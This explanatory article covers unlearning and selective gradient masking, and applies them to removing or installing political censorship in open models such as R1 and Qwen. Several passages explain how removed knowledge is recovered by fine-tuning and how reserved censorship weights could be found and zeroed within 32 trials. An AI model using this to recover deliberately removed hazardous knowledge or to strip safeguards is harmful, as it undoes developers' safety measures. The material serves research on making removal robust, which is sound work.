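*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. Often the model stops showing the knowledge but keeps it in its weights. Deeb and Roger reported in 2024 that fine-tuning could often recover supposedly unlearned information. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites their result along with studies in which the information returned after training on unrelated tasks or when someone rephrased the question.

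A toy model shows why recovery can be quick. Let the score of the correct answer about fact i be

scoreᵢ = g × kᵢ

where kᵢ is how well the network has stored that fact and g is a gate that controls whether stored facts reach the output. Suppose the network has stored 1,000 facts with k = 5, and unlearning lowers g from 1 to 0.1. Every score falls from 5 to 0.5. Someone who then trains the model on ten of the facts can raise their scores by raising g, which also restores the other 990. In a model that never saw the facts, every k is 0, and training on ten facts teaches only those ten.

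Real networks have no single gate, but a good test of unlearning also distinguishes blocked knowledge from erased knowledge. Researchers retrain the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then ask about the others. If it answers those correctly too, retraining probably restored access to stored knowledge instead of teaching the facts again.

Shilov and colleagues measured how quickly models recover removed knowledge. They trained small models on Wikipedia, removed biology in different ways, and then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles. After unlearning with RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on unwanted text, a model took 50 fine-tuning steps to predict biology as well as a model that had never lost it. A model trained without any articles labelled as biology took 325 steps. The gap was wider in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested larger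 models against other post-training methods.

Many of the facts that political censorship keeps out of R1's and Qwen's answers are still in the models' weights. Knowledge that stays in the weights can be recovered, which makes unlearning unreliable for hazardous biology but helps anyone who wants to remove censorship. This would explain why Casademunt and colleagues could draw out facts about Chinese politics using training data on other subjects.

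### Could removed censorship return?

Retraining a model to stop censoring is also an attempt to make it unlearn the habit of withholding. The components that produced the censored answers may remain but have less influence on the output. A later developer who fine-tunes the model for customer service could accidentally strengthen them again, especially if the new training data includes answers from another censored model.

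Whether the removal of censorship lasts through further training is an open question. Interpretic, Nous and Hirundo compared the original models with the modified ones but did not measure what happens after another round of training. The closest evidence is that R1 1776's refusals returned after compression, which shows that the old behaviour was still recoverable, but that experiment involved no further training. According to Cybernews, Nous says that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away", which would apply to restoring censorship as well as removing it.

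To test whether the removal lasts, researchers could fine-tune the uncensored model on ordinary, non-political conversations, then repeat the political questions in several languages. If censored answers became more common, such training would be enough to restore the censorship.

A second experiment could test whether some of the censorship remains after removal by teaching it again. Researchers would train two models on censored answers, one with its censorship removed and one that never had it, and count how many examples each needed before it gave censored answers to half of a set of new questions. If the first needed five and the second 30, the removal probably left much of the mechanism in place. The two models should have the same pretraining, because otherwise the difference might come from how much official text each had already been trained on.

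Choosing the source of new training data is also difficult, and a developer who doesn't check it could replace one set of censored answers with another. According to the Russian article, Nous planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra for the retraining but concluded that this model was itself too influenced by Chinese values, so it used Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, instead.

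### Reserving weights before training

Instead of searching a finished model for a behaviour, a developer can decide in advance where the network will learn it. Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, the computer calculates a *gradient* for each weight, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the prediction error. It then adjusts the weight:

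new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the training text:

new weight = old weight − (step size × mask × gradient)

If the mask for a weight is 0, the text can't change that weight. A developer can therefore set the mask so that text labelled as biology changes only one region of the network, and delete that region later.

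Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called *selective gradient masking*. In their Wikipedia model, which had 254 million weights, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They then treated three groups of articles differently.

| Training text | While the model makes predictions | When the weights change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights change |
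| Labelled as another subject | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights can change |

The second group teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero permanently. The earlier form of gradient routing blocked gradients at the components' activations, which also altered the gradients reaching other weights. The new variant calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before updating the weights. In the researchers' tests, it removed more of the target knowledge and did less harm to other knowledge.

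The main advantage over filtering is tolerance of missed labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine the Spanish to reserved weights. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it:

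leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Training on unlabelled Spanish text apparently changes mainly the reserved weights, because they already represent Spanish and the model uses them when it reads more Spanish. Measurements of the gradients support this explanation. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

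On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the biology, the same as with the strict filter and seven times as many as with RMU. The model became slightly worse at predicting other text, as if it had been trained with about 5 or 6 percent less computation.

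These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions. The researchers also expect that users could get around the removal by supplying the missing facts in a prompt, as they can with filtering.

### Adapters that can be taken off

A developer can get a similar separation after pretraining with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. LoRA, described earlier, is the best-known kind. Shilov and colleagues compare it to their method because both use the whole network to make predictions but train only selected weights.

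A company could finish an uncensored assistant and then train a LoRA adapter on official answers. If the company supplies the adapter as a separate file, a user can leave it out and run exactly the original assistant. The censorship the adapter added would be confined in the strict sense. Further training of the original wouldn't bring that censorship back unless the model learned it again from the new data.

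The company could instead merge the adapter into the main weights and publish only the result. A user without the original weights then couldn't simply subtract the adapter. Having the base model wouldn't be enough, because the difference between it and the finished assistant includes everything from post-training, and subtracting that would remove the ability to follow instructions along with the censorship.

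An adapter also can't isolate anything the model learned before the adapter was trained. Qwen3.5's base model already gives some official answers in chat format, so an adapter trained on top of it would hold only the censorship added later.

### Would a censor want a removable part?

Selective gradient masking could in principle separate censored behaviour as well as knowledge. A developer would label examples of refusals and official answers, and let training on them update only reserved attention heads and neurons. The developer would then train the rest of the network on factual answers with the reserved parts switched off. Deleting the reserved weights should leave a model that answers factually. But the method's tests on languages and biology don't show that it can isolate behaviour that depends on recognising a subject and then selecting what to write about it.

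Separating the official text in a pretraining corpus would be harder. Government news contains names, dates and ordinary facts as well as political positions, and deleting everything learned from it would remove both. Tolerating missed labels would help with the many copies on other websites, but not with a single article that mixes useful facts and propaganda.

Such a design might suit a company that keeps its weights private. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run can produce two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. The company could serve the censored version in one country and the other version abroad. The censored version would presumably be acceptable under the Chinese rules as long as its answers met the standard before any output filtering.

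If the model's weights are openly published, anyone who knew which ones were reserved for censorship could set them to zero in seconds. Keeping the location secret might not help much. If the developer had reserved the same-numbered attention head in every layer of a model with 32 heads per layer, a user could find the number in at most 32 trials by switching off the heads with each number in turn. Choosing a different head in each layer would make the search longer, but the user could also retrain the model to remove the censorship without finding the heads.

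A government that wanted lasting control over open models would have more reason to use the method the opposite way. It could have the developer route independent accounts of a banned subject into reserved weights, then delete those weights before publication. The published model would lack the facts rather than withhold them, so users would have to teach it the subject from other sources.
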